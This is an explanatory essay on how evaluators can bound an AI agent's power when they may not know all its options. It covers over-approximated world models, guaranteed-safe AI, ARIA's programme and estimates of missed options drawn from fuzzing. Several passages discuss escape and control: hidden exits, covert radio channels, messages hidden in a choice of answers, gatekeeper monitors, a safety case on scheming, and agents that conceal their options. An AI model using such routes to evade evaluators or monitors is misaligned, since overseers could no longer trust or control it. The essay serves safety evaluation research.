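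Nayebi lists three alternatives to the impossible demand. Evaluators can restrict themselves to a class of agents for which the question is computable, accept statistical guarantees, or rely on incentives, detection and response. Nayebi thinks people are unlikely to restrict the class of agents and chooses the other two. A statistical guarantee still allows some chance of failure. For example, if an evaluator runs an agent 1,000 times independently and sees no violation, she can be 95% confident only that the chance of a violation per run is below about 0.3% under the conditions she tested.

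In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) model an agent as a language model that repeatedly asks a computer to run programs and reads the results. The agent is unsafe if it ever requests a program from a dangerous class. They examine the case where there are limits on how many results the agent can keep in view, how large each result can be, and how long each program can run. The agent can then be in only finitely many situations, so a deterministic run must either stop or repeat itself. If there is also an algorithm for recognising dangerous programs, the evaluator can determine whether the agent is unsafe by simulating the run.

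Such a simulation may take far too long. Franco and Gershenson prove that the bounded problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory and no limit on time. An agent that can see only 100 results, each a single digit, could face 10^100 different situations. Removing any one of the three limits makes the problem undecidable again.

They also prove that any certification method that never wrongly approves an agent must fail to approve some safe ones. Their example is an agent that keeps checking whether the method has certified it, and does something dangerous if it has. A method that never wrongly approves an agent can't certify this one, so the agent never does anything dangerous. Such an agent exists for every method, but the one an evaluator has to assess may be nothing like it. She can approve only the agents she can prove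 safe and reject the rest, though some of those she rejects will be harmless.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no algorithm can certify safety for all the finite systems that an AI might turn itself into. The argument relies on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, which states that no procedure can list all the statements in a sufficiently expressive logical language that are true of every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita is responding to Melo and colleagues, who proposed in 2025 that restricting an AI system to finite configurations that always halt would make its safety decidable.

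Gumbau Mezquita accepts that one fixed finite structure can be checked, though perhaps not quickly. The evaluator's model of the room is such a structure. She can start from the robot's present state, mark every state an action might lead to, and repeat from the marked states until she finds no new ones. If her model has N states, she will finish within N rounds and will have found every state the robot can reach in the model. The search does not test the list of actions and effects she started with, so if that list omits the hatch, she will still conclude that the robot cannot reach the roof.

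## The view that a cautious model can cover what the evaluator does not know

An evaluator who expects to have missed something can let the robot in her model do anything she cannot rule out, rather than model her best guess about the room. The model, called an *over-approximation*, then includes everything the robot can really do. It will also include many exits that do not exist, so the score will usually be too high. But she can accept an error in that direction if she wants assurance that the robot has little power.

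### From a lower bound to an upper bound

The proof for lower bounds also works with the model and the true environment swapped. If every policy in the true environment has an exact counterpart in the model, the model's optimal value is at least as high as the true one for every goal, so modelled POWER ≥ true POWER. Modelled POWER is then also at least as high as knowledge-relative power, which never exceeds true POWER.

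An evaluator who cautiously assumes that nobody ever locks the listed doors has still left out the hatch. To cover it, she has to model where the robot could end up rather than list its exits. If the robot moves at no more than two metres per second and its battery lasts ten minutes, it will stop within 1,200 metres of where it started. A model in which it can reach any place within that distance covers the hatch, the loose grating and every undiscovered exit, provided that nothing else carries the robot.

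The evaluator may be unable to describe some of those places. Kearns and Singh sent every unfamiliar transition to an extra state where the agent receives no reward, which gave them a lower bound. If the extra state instead gives the highest possible reward under every goal, the same construction gives an upper bound. But if the robot might reach that state in one step from anywhere, the upper bound is 1, and she already knew that POWER cannot exceed 1.

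Knowing a little about the missing options can tighten the bound a great deal. Suppose the evaluator knows that the room has exactly one duct besides the three doors, and that it leads to one of 97 other places. Wherever it leads, the robot has four exits and a POWER of 4/5. If she does not know how many ducts there are, she has to allow for a duct to each of the 97 places, and her bound rises to 100/101, or about 0.99.

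### Guaranteed-safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to base the safety of advanced systems on models of this kind. In their design, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world outside it, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then either proves that the system meets the specification in that world model or bounds the probability that it fails to. Under their definition, the model should include all future effects relevant to the specification, and these should be "conservatively overapproximated" where feasible.

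One way to do this is to use what they call a sound abstraction, a simpler model that allows every step the detailed system could take. For example, an evaluator might replace the robot's exact position with the name of the room it is in. If the robot can reach the corridor from even one spot in the room, the simpler model must let it go from the room to the corridor. The earlier model of the gate was an over-approximation in this sense. It let a robot without a key through because a robot with a key could open the gate.

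Some of the uncertainty in these models has no probabilities attached. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished it from risks with known odds. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend treating human behaviour this way, because they doubt that any model of it can be both interpretable and highly accurate. The world model would contain a set of possible behaviours for each person, without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier would have to check the specification against all of them. Suppose a guard may have locked the third door. An evaluator who gives each possibility an even chance scores the robot at the average of 2/3 and 3/4, about 0.71. If she assigns no probabilities, she takes the higher score, 0.75, which is a valid bound whether or not the door is locked.

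Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Causal models that experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics rank higher still. The top level uses no model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. The evaluator cannot have left anything out at that level, but she can verify very little. A program might satisfy "never send the command that lifts the panel" in every possible world, but whether it satisfies "never reach the roof" depends on how the building is made.

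The level that relies on physics partly answers Yudkowsky. Physics is unfinished, but Dalrymple and colleagues argue that its best theories are completely accurate in certain domains, and that effects such as quantum gravity appear irrelevant to present AI systems. A proof would also have to show that the system never leaves the conditions in which those theories hold. The obstacle they stress is that building and checking models based on these theories would be immensely complex computationally.

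They anticipate the objection that the world is too complicated to model well enough, and give three replies. The first is that the guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. But the evaluator still needs a value for ε that holds for whatever policy the agent chooses. If a robot knows about the hatch and heads straight for it, the model is certain to be wrong at the first step.

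Their second reply is that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI reliably carrying out complicated plans, and that if an AI can do that, it must be possible to build sufficiently accurate world models. But the evaluator's model has to cover every route to the roof, which is a larger task than accurately modeling the one route the robot needs. Even if an accurate model exists, it may exist only inside the agent.

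The third reply is that any strategy for making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, and making them explicit helps when a colleague reads the model and asks about the ceiling, but it doesn't help with an assumption that nobody noticed they were making.

### The price of caution

The calculations in this part and the next are original. Suppose one agent can reach four places and another can reach only one. By the k/(k + 1) rule, their true scores are 0.8 and 0.5. If the evaluator cannot rule out 1,000 outcomes for either agent, both score 1,000/1,001, or 0.999, and the measure no longer separates them. Empowerment has the same problem, because its upper bound is 9.97 bits for both.

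The bound becomes weak well before 1,000. She has to rule out all but four outcomes to show that an agent's POWER is at most 0.8, and all but nine to show that it is at most 0.9. Comparing agents is just as demanding, because she can be certain that one agent has less power than another only if the outcomes she cannot rule out for the first are fewer than the outcomes she has confirmed for the second.

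Over-approximation works better for questions about particular outcomes, which are the kind that matter in a safety specification. Suppose ten of the 1,000 places contain something dangerous, and the evaluator can prove that the robot will never get through the walls around them. The robot's power score falls by only about 0.00001, but she has shown that it cannot achieve any goal that requires being in one of those ten places, even though she knows almost nothing about the other 990. An evaluator who can say which outcomes she fears may therefore get a useful guarantee from a model that is far too loose to give a useful power score.

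### Physical limits and narrow interfaces

A physical limit keeps the score informative only if it leaves few possible outcomes. The area within 1,200 metres of the robot could contain thousands of places. If the robot's battery lasted five seconds, it could travel at most ten metres, and she might be able to inspect everything within reach. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest hardware that provably works only in one location or for a limited time, which would help her in the same way. She would still have to rule out other influences, such as a radio signal that the robot sends before its battery runs out.

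A narrow interface can limit power without any model of what lies beyond it. Suppose an agent may send a single message, chosen from m options, before people switch it off. Its empowerment is at most log₂ m, because a channel cannot carry more information than its input contains. With independent, uniform rewards, its POWER is at most m/(m + 1), even if each message leads to a lottery over thousands of outcomes. If we drew the result of each lottery in advance and showed the results to the agent, it would do at least as well as without them, and it would be choosing among at most m outcomes.

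An agent that can answer only yes or no therefore has a POWER of at most 2/3 and an empowerment of at most one bit. If it can also stay silent, the limits rise to 3/4 and 1.58 bits. If it can give its yes or no at any one of 100 distinguishable moments, it has 200 possible messages, and the limit on POWER is 0.995. A form with ten yes-or-no boxes allows 1,024 messages, which raises the limit to 0.999.

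Researchers who defend guaranteed-safe AI have proposed a way to limit the number of messages a system can send, even when its answer is long. People would accept a solution only if the system also proved that it was the only correct one. The system could then only give that solution or decline, so it would have one bit of influence and could not hide a message by choosing among good answers.

These limits restrict how many ways the agent can steer events, but not how serious those events are. If engineers have agreed to start a reactor when the agent outputs "yes", one bit is enough to start it. The evaluator also has to be sure that the agent has no other channel. Yudkowsky imagined a program that used its transistors as a radio, a channel its designers had not thought of.

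### What critics say cannot be covered

Some critics doubt that anyone can write an over-approximation of the real world that is both sound and informative. One asks how the method could produce such a model of human psychology, or a specification that an AI system will not exploit that psychology. In the room, if the evaluator cannot rule out any response a guard might have to a message, then a robot that can send the guard one message may be able to get anything done that the guard can do, and her model has to include all of those possibilities.

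The published reply concedes much of this. It says the approach is a poor fit for safe chatbots because natural language is too open a domain to specify formally. It recommends the method for areas that scientists already understand well and where individual behaviour matters little or averages out, such as electrical grids and supply chains. It also limits the method to systems that cannot discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone, which excludes many of the agents that Yudkowsky calls strongly uncontainable. The two sides therefore agree more than their language suggests about agents that talk to people, but they disagree about how much valuable work can be done without such agents.

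Their argument about viruses shows what an over-approximation can do. A critic objects that predicting the harm from a new virus would require simulating a whole human body. A defender answers that it would be enough to reject every sequence whose proteins might let the virus into a human cell, though this would also reject some useful gene therapies. But the check covers only cell entry. The critic had pointed out that a genetic sequence can do damage in other ways, and somebody still has to list them.

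Another criticism is that verifying one system does not rule out unknown faults in the systems around it. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a formal tool to look for errors in part of its landing system. The resulting guarantee covered the logic of the design, but not a defective transistor or the landing itself. Similarly, a proof that the robot's program is free of errors would not reveal a faulty lock that another company had fitted to the door. Critics also ask how a buyer could confirm that the machine in front of her is the one the proof describes.

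Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware. They suggest building larger systems from simple sensors, memory devices and processors that come with their own proofs, including a protocol that reveals failure or tampering. Defenders would also add a monitor that hands control to a simpler backup system when something happens that the model does not allow. The monitor would detect the hatch only once the robot had begun to use it, and only if the monitor was tracking something that the hatch affects. It is most valuable when the backup system can still undo the damage.

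Arguments that stop short of proof also depend on assumptions about an AI system's surroundings. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model cannot cause severe harm by covertly pursuing objectives its developers did not intend. The reviewers say they should have a model of the environment in which people will use the system, since the developers must have assumed one, explicitly or not. DeepMind's argument applies to "internal deployment" but does not make clear whether that means a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

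### What became of the programme

Dalrymple pursued the idea as the first director of a £59 million British government programme, described in *Safeguarded AI* by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees. Its backers hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that would check the AI's proposals before they took effect.

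In November 2025 ARIA announced a change of direction, which its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) attributes to the speed of progress in AI. Nora Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, describes the changes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026. The programme cancelled its work on training specialised AI systems and moved the £18 million set aside for it to software tools for modelling and proof. ARIA also dropped a planned funding call for applications that combine software with physical processes, and the first applications will be in cybersecurity. Ammann judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Dalrymple, now a technical adviser, discusses his move towards a different approach to alignment in The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*.

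Nobody involved says the programme changed course because over-approximation had failed. But software is where an evaluator has the best chance of writing a nearly complete model, because programmers have already written down the states and transitions. Ammann's precedent is seL4, the core of an operating system, which withstood sustained attack by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Such proofs have historically taken far more effort as systems grew, and she hopes AI will reduce that effort. The modelling language is still meant to handle both probabilities and Knightian uncertainty, but the programme is due to end in 2027 and will probably produce evidence about verified software well before anyone uses it to model a room with people in it.

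### Why an ordinary model has no place for unawareness

Economists have tried the less demanding approach of keeping the best-guess model and attaching a weight and a value to whatever it lacks. They first had to get around Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini's 1998 theorem that standard state-space models cannot represent unawareness.

In a standard model, an event is a set of states. The states in which someone knows an event E form another event, K(E), and the states in which she is unaware of E form a third, U(E). The theorem makes three assumptions about unawareness:

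- If she is unaware of E, she does not know E, and she does not know that she does not know it.
- She never knows that she is unaware of E.
- If she is unaware of E, she is also unaware that she is unaware of it.

Let E be "there is a hatch", and suppose the evaluator is unaware of E. By the third assumption, she is unaware of U(E). The first assumption, applied to U(E), then implies that she does not know that she does not know U(E). But by the second assumption, she does not know U(E) in any state, so "she does not know U(E)" is true in every state. She therefore does not know something that is true in every state of the model.

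In standard models, nobody can be unaware of anything. Knowing an event means having excluded every state in which it is false, and a universal truth is false in no state, so everyone knows it. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini also considered weaker models, in which people may fail to know universal truths but still know whatever follows from the things they do know. Since a universal truth follows from everything, a person who is unaware of the hatch, and so fails to know such a truth, can't know anything else in these models either.

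Under the second assumption, the evaluator cannot know that she is unaware of the hatch in particular. She can still suspect that there is something she has not thought of. Karni and Vierø developed a theory of this "awareness of unawareness" in 2017. They add a residual consequence, "none of the above", to the known consequences of an action. A person's choices then reveal how likely she thinks this residual consequence is and how much she would value it.

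### A weight for the unforeseen

Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, apply the same idea to someone who acts on a possibly mistaken model of causes and effects. (Joseph Halpern is also a co-author of the guaranteed-safe proposal.) They value an action a as a mixture:

value of a = ξ(a) · v* + (1 − ξ(a)) · modelled value of a

Here ξ(a) is her subjective probability that the action will produce something her model cannot explain, and v* is her best guess at the value of such a discovery. The modelled value includes the benefits of later choices. She revises ξ as she gains experience, but the paper does not specify the rule.

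One of their examples is a governor in colonial India who offers a bounty for dead cobras and does not foresee that people will breed cobras to collect it. He expects a payoff of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it, but the bounty brings him −5. Suppose he had set v* at −5 for the bounty and expected no surprises from doing nothing. Ignoring later periods, he would have rejected the bounty if he had given a surprise more than one chance in four, even without thinking of cobra farms.

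The formula is about choosing actions, but an evaluator can borrow it for a power score. Suppose her model gives the robot 0.75. She puts a weight of 10% on options she has not foreseen and takes the most cautious value for them, v* = 1. Her adjusted score is

0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.775

This is still below the 0.8 that the robot has with the hatch, so the adjusted score is not an upper bound, even with v* at its maximum. She would need a weight of 20% to reach 0.8.

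Unlike the over-approximation, the mixture can still separate two agents. If one has a modelled score of 0.75 and the other 2/3, a weight of 10% on each gives 0.775 and 0.7. But using the same weight and v* for every agent never changes their order, so the evaluator who compared the two corridors and missed several exits on the left would still rank the corridors wrongly. If she raises the second agent's weight to 40%, perhaps because it is more capable, its score rises to 0.8 and the order reverses. Her ranking would then depend mostly on the two weights.

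The evaluator needs a basis for the 10%, and Yudkowsky's figure of 1/3 doesn't help because he did not derive it from data. She could count how often earlier models of similar systems turned out to lack an option that somebody later used, or estimate from her own search how much remains unfound. A count of past cases leaves out the options that nobody noticed. If the agents in those cases were weaker than the one she is assessing, they may also have failed to find options that this one would find. Neither method gives her v*, which depends on what the missing options would make possible.

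Experience with the agent can also mislead her. Halpern and colleagues describe an imaginary tribe that prays before dawn every day because it believes the sun would not rise otherwise. Each sunrise is consistent with the belief, so the tribe never skips the prayer and never learns that the belief is false. An evaluator who sees the robot use only the doors may be in the same position. If she assumes that a robot with a hidden exit would use it on half of all days, five days without a surprise lower the weight she gives to a hidden exit from 10% to about 0.35%. But if the robot had no reason to go to the roof on any of those days, they are no evidence about the hatch, and she should have kept the weight at 10%.

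## Can an evaluator find the missing options by searching?

An evaluator who gives a 10% weight to options she has not foreseen can try to justify a lower weight by looking for them. Before the robot uses the hatch, she can tap the walls, lift the ceiling panels, study the building plans, and add whatever she finds to her model. If she finds nothing, she has to decide how much, if at all, to lower the weight.

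### A decision maker who searches for her own actions

Halpern and colleagues model this problem mathematically with an *explore* action, which leaves the state unchanged and sometimes reveals a new action. The *discovery probability* D(j, t) is the chance that the decision maker's t-th exploration succeeds, given that j actions are missing and the earlier t − 1 explorations found nothing.

She does not learn D by searching. Halpern and colleagues treat it as her own subjective estimate and give it to the learning algorithm as an input. How it changes with t depends on the kind of search. Someone feeling for the power button on a new phone has a limited surface to cover, so her chance rises with every spot she eliminates. If she tests points at random in a fixed space, her chance stays the same. For someone looking for a proof, they expect it to fall, because she comes to doubt that a proof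 exists. (Since D already assumes that there is something to find, a better reason is that she tries the easy approaches first.)

The probability that she has still not found a single missing action after t searches is a product:

P(missed after t searches) = (1 − D(1, 1)) · (1 − D(1, 2)) · … · (1 − D(1, t))

Because 1 − x is never more than e^(−x), this product is at most e^(−S), where S = D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + … + D(1, t). If S grows without limit, the probability of a miss shrinks to zero. If S stays bounded and every chance is below 1, that probability levels off above zero.

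Halpern and colleagues prove that in the finite case no algorithm can guarantee a reward close to the optimum, provided the missing action is worth having. This remains true even if the decision maker knows every state, the number of missing actions and the highest possible reward. In the infinite case, their algorithm URMAX does come close to the optimum, and it needs none of that information. (If there is only one state, the impossibility result uses D(j, t) for the actual number of missing actions.)

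The condition that every chance is below 1 excludes searches that are certain to succeed. If the hatch is behind one of 100 ceiling panels and the evaluator lifts them one at a time, her chance is 1/100 on the first panel, 1/99 on the second and 1 on the last. She is certain to find the hatch even though the sum of these chances is finite.

How long she needs to search depends on how fast the sum grows. If it grows at least in proportion to ln T, where T is the number of searches, URMAX learns in polynomial time. If it grows only in proportion to ln(ln T + 1), the time is exponential in 1/δ, where δ is the probability of failure she will accept.

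### What 459 failed searches show

Suppose one option is missing and each search has a 1% chance of finding it. The probability that t searches all miss it is 0.99^t, which first drops below 1% at t = 459.

Now suppose that the chance on the t-th search is 1/(t + 1)², an example that Halpern and colleagues work out. Each factor in the product is t(t + 2)/(t + 1)², and nearly everything cancels, which leaves

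P(missed after t searches) = (t + 2)/(2(t + 1))

After 459 searches this is 461/920, or about 0.501, and it never falls below one half. This searcher starts with better chances than the other, 25% on her first search and more than 1% on each of the first eight. But her chances add up to only about 0.645 however long she continues.

The table adds two original examples. The chance in the second row gives polynomial time, and the chance in the third row gives exponential time.

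| Chance on the t-th search | Probability of a miss after 459 searches | Searches needed for under 10% | Searches needed for under 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 230 | 459 |
| 1/(t + 1) | 0.0022 | 10 | 100 |
| ln(1 + 1/t)/(1 + ln(t + 1)) | 0.14 | 8,103 | about 10^43 |
| 1/(t + 1)² | 0.501 | never | never |

These are probabilities of missing an option that exists. To find the probability that one exists, the evaluator has to combine them with her initial weight. If she starts at 10%, 459 failed searches reduce it to about 0.1% under the assumption in the first row and about 5.3% under the assumption in the last. Her conclusion therefore depends heavily on a curve that she had to assume.

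She can still learn something about the curve from the record. If an option does exist, and she initially thought the first and last rows equally likely, then after 459 failures the probability of the last row rises to 98%. The longer she fails, the more reason she has to think that any option she hasn't found is hard for her to find.

A falling curve can also come from ordinary uncertainty about difficulty. If the evaluator thinks every success rate p between 0 and 1 is equally likely, averaging (1 − p)^t over those rates gives 1/(t + 1), the second row of the table. Suppose instead that she gives a 50% chance that her method cannot find the option, and a 1% chance of success per search if it can. The probability that 459 searches all miss is then 0.505, almost the same as in the last row. More searches can never bring it below the probability she gives to a blind spot. Mahran showed that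 an observer cannot rule out a blind spot just by looking again.

### Searching for another agent's options

The theorem concerns an agent looking for its own actions. Applying it to an evaluator looking for another agent's actions is an inference that Halpern and colleagues do not draw. The product formula still applies, because it holds for any series of searches. Other parts of their model fit the evaluator less well.

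When *explore* succeeds, the decision maker gains an action and learns its effects by trying it. An evaluator who lifts the right panel sees a dark duct and may have no way to send anything through it. Yudkowsky's tenth-century evaluator could look at the plans for an air conditioner and still record a failed search. For an evaluator, D must be the chance that she both finds the option and understands what it does.

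Halpern and colleagues also assume that a new action is at least as easy to find when more of them are missing. They describe a family of problems in which this fails, with D(j, t) = 1/(t + j), so that the probability of finding nothing in t searches is j/(t + j). The chance that 990 searches all fail is then at most 1% if one to ten actions are missing, but about 90% if 9,000 are. A decision maker can therefore learn to do well in these problems only if she knows an upper limit on the number of actions. An evaluator of a very capable agent may face such a problem, because the knowledge that gives the agent more options could also make each of them harder for her to find.

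In a more recent model, described in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) assume that an agent has a fixed list of actions, some of which lead to states it does not know exist. This assumption suits a learner much better than an evaluator. When the agent reaches such a state, it first assigns the state the average value of the states it knows, then learns from experience. Zhu, Yang and colleagues prove that the agent's total loss, compared with an agent that had the best policy from the start, grows more slowly than the number of attempts.

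The proof relies on a "homeland condition" that, with high probability, no unknown state is worth more than the average known one. In the room example, the roof would almost never be the best place to go, so leaving it out would hardly lower the score. The condition therefore assumes away most of the error the evaluator is worried about.

Random exploration can also be slow. *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (Rong, Halpern and Saxena, 2016) applied the theory to a humanoid robot learning to walk. According to *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2019), that problem had around 1,000 states, whereas an agent that learns about unforeseen factors from an expert's advice can handle about a million. An evaluator would benefit from similar advice, but the agent she is assessing may be the only expert on its own options and may be unwilling to help.

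### Estimating what remains from what turned up once

Software testers face the evaluator's problem too. Many use a *fuzzer*, which automatically generates inputs, runs a program on each one and checks for crashes. The program may still have bugs after a week without a crash. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares the tester to an ecologist who has trapped insects in a rainforest and wants to know how many species she has yet to see. The inputs correspond to individual insects, and the species to kinds of behaviour, such as the paths a program can take through its code.

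Ecologists and testers can both use an estimate that Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, and that I. J. Good worked on with him. If f₁ is the number of species that have turned up exactly once in n samples, then

chance that the next sample is a new species ≈ f₁/n

Of the n samples, f₁ are the only ones of their species. If we shuffle the samples, the last one therefore has an f₁/n chance of belonging to a species that none of the others belongs to. The next sample we draw is compared with n earlier samples instead of n − 1, so its chance of belonging to a new species is nearly the same.

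Böhme ran a popular fuzzer called AFL on libjpeg-turbo, which many browsers use to read images. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths, 447 of them only once. The estimated chance that the next input would find a new path was therefore 447 in 63.6 million, or about one in 142,000. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had been found only once, and the estimate had fallen to one in 1.3 million. No input had caused a crash, so any input that would cause one must belong to a species the fuzzer had not yet seen. The estimated chance of finding a new path is therefore also an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next input crashes the program.

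To compute a power score, an evaluator needs the number of missing options more than the chance of finding one on the next try. Böhme estimates that number with a formula from ecology, f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of species seen exactly once and exactly twice. After 12 hours, with 447 paths seen once and 70 seen twice, the formula gave about 1,430 missing paths, for a total of about 6,370. By the end of a week the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408, so the early estimate was probably almost 1,000 too high.

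An evaluator could use the formula in the same way. If she found nine exits in trial runs, three seen only once and two seen twice, she would estimate that 2.25 were missing and raise her POWER score from 0.90 to about 0.92.

The estimated probability of a new discovery can also be much too high. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, imagine a program whose 100th run enters a long branch of code for the first time. The number of code elements seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021, which raises f₁/n from 0.04 to 10.21, an impossible value for a probability. They instead count the runs that contain at least one such element, which gives an estimate of 0.03. On eight real programs, their method's median error was one fifth that of the older estimate. The older estimate could also be too high in the room, where one trip through the hatch might reveal fifty new places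 that all depend on one discovery.

### When the agent searches differently

All these estimates assume that the next sample comes from the same source as the earlier ones. That is reasonable for a tester deciding whether another day of fuzzing is worthwhile. But the evaluator wants to know what the agent will find, and the agent may not search the way she does.

The hypothetical sequence of forty joystick moves that makes Pac-Man overwrite its own memory is one of 4^40, or about 10^24, possible sequences, so a tester who plays a billion random games has almost no chance of trying it. If every kind of ending she has seen has come up at least twice, her estimate of the chance that the next random game ends in a new way is zero, which is very nearly correct. But the estimate applies only to random play, so she can't use it to judge what an agent that knows the sequence could do.

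The following bound is original. Let U be the chance that the tester's next input does something new, and suppose the agent is at most r times as likely as the tester to produce any given input. The agent's chance of doing something the tester has not seen is at most r·U. With the 24-hour figure for libjpeg-turbo, this bound is 0.08% when r is 1,000. Once r exceeds about 1.3 million, the bound is above 1 and therefore uninformative. For the joystick sequence, r is about 10^24.

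Böhme discusses a version of this problem in *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018). It is easy to write a small program with a branch that random inputs almost never reach, which casts doubt on extrapolating from tests. He replies that the estimates do not depend on any assumption about how rare the behaviours are, and that typical programs do not look like this counterexample. This is a good answer for accidental bugs, but a weaker one for an option that an agent has looked for because it is useful, or has kept to itself because nobody else is likely to find it.

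He also points out that a fuzzer can trigger a flaw without recognising it. A tool that checks for memory errors, for example, would miss an input that gives an ordinary user an administrator's powers. His guarantees therefore cover only the kinds of flaw the tester's tools can detect and the inputs the fuzzer can generate. Most fuzzers never vary the operating system or the date, for instance. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023), in *Reachable Coverage*, note that a tester can analyse a program's structure to get an upper limit on how much code a fuzzer could reach, but that no method can determine for every program whether a given piece of code is reachable.

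The estimates can be wrong even when the tester is predicting her own search, if that search adapts to what it finds. AFL keeps any input that reaches new code and tries variations on it, so one discovery makes others more likely. In the libjpeg-turbo experiment, the fuzzer had covered 70.5% of the program's statements after ten minutes. The forecast for the fifteenth minute was 71.7%, but the actual figure was 83.3%.

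In 2018 Böhme judged the resulting bias to be reasonably small. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the standard estimates substantially understate the risk for fuzzers of this kind. A tester who relied on them might need to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer to reach the level of safety she thought she had. The paper proposed new estimators that account for the bias. A capable agent would probably be more like such a fuzzer than like someone trying inputs at random, because each thing it learned would suggest where to look next.

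The robot's circumstances would also affect where it looked. In Halpern and colleagues' formula for unforeseen outcomes, an action that might reveal something new becomes more attractive when the known actions are worth less. An evaluator who locks the three doors to reduce the robot's power therefore gives it more reason to examine the ceiling. Trial runs with the doors open would not show her how hard it would look once they were locked.

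Researchers are still working out when they can trust these estimates. One hypothesis is that the bias from learning is smallest when the number of species seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. After 24 hours, libjpeg-turbo had 95 species seen once and 42 seen twice, so by that standard it was too early to trust the estimates. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, explain that such hypotheses have been hard to test because nobody knows the true number of reachable behaviours in a real program. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes using artificial programs for which that number is known.

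An evaluator could do the same by hiding exits in practice rooms and recording how many searches her team needs to find them. This would give her a discovery curve based on data, but only for exits that somebody on her side could think of. The curve for the robot's own discoveries could be much lower.

### More searchers

A second searcher who works independently and has the same 1% chance of finding the option on each search only saves time, since two people making 230 searches each do about as well as one person making 460. A colleague with different blind spots can help more. Suppose each searcher has an even chance of being unable to find a given option at all. If their blind spots are independent, the probability that none of them can find it falls to about 3% with five searchers and below 1% with seven. But if one option in five is hidden from all of them for the same reason, perhaps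 because they all trained in the same place, adding searchers cannot bring the probability of a miss below 20%.

Comparing two searchers' lists gives another estimate of how many options neither has found. Suppose the robot has 25 options, of which the evaluator finds 20 and a colleague finds 15, with 12 on both lists. She found 12 of his 15, or 80%, so if they worked independently, her 20 should be about 80% of the total. That gives a total of 25, and since the two lists together contain 23, two are still missing. If the two think alike, 14 of his 15 might be on her list. The same calculation then gives a total of about 21.4, and their lists together contain 21, so they would conclude that hardly anything was left when they had missed four. The more alike two searchers are, the more their lists tend to overlap, and the more this method underestimates how many options they missed.

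The same concern applies to AI systems used as searchers. They are easy to run in large numbers, but a thousand runs of one model may be more like one searcher working for a long time than a thousand colleagues. Good and Turing's estimate can still be useful. If two exits appear in only one run each, out of 1,000 independent runs, it puts the chance that the next run finds a new exit at about 0.2%. Lee and Böhme's method puts it at about 0.1% if both exits appeared in the same run. These estimates apply only to that model with those instructions. If the runs share notes, they are no longer independent, and the evaluator has the same problem as the testers whose fuzzers learn.

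Testers already use language models in this way. In *Hallucinating Certificates*, Paracha, Posluns and colleagues (2026) use them to test how programs check the certificates that identify websites. They use differential testing, which gives the same input to several programs that should behave alike and looks for disagreements. A disagreement shows that at least one program is doing something unexpected, even if the tester did not know the right answer in advance. This helps her notice flaws that she would otherwise trigger without noticing. It does not help if every program has the same flaw, or if nobody generates the input that would expose it.

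The best searcher for the evaluator's purpose would be a copy of the agent. It would know what the agent knows and tend to look where the agent looks, so r would be close to 1, and a low estimate from its runs would be evidence about the agent, not only about the evaluator's team. The estimate would still become outdated if the agent kept learning after the test. It would also depend on the copy searching as hard for the evaluator as the agent would for itself and reporting everything it found.

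## Can the agent's options be read from the agent, and what if it conceals them?

The robot knows about the hatch, so instead of searching for it, the evaluator might try to find out what the robot knows. She could infer this from its choices, estimate its power from its behaviour, or ask it.

### Reconstructing the agent's model from its choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its policy determines the transition probabilities of its environment to within a known error. An evaluator can calculate these probabilities by giving the agent goals and noting what it does, without looking inside it.

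In their setting, a simple goal is to reach one of a set of states or take a particular action, now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can be joined into sequences, and sequences into either-or goals, which the agent achieves by completing any one of the sequences. A goal's depth n is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

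For example, suppose the third door sticks, and each push opens it with probability p. The evaluator offers the robot a choice of two tasks:

- Raise the left arm, then push the door 100 times and have it open at most k times.
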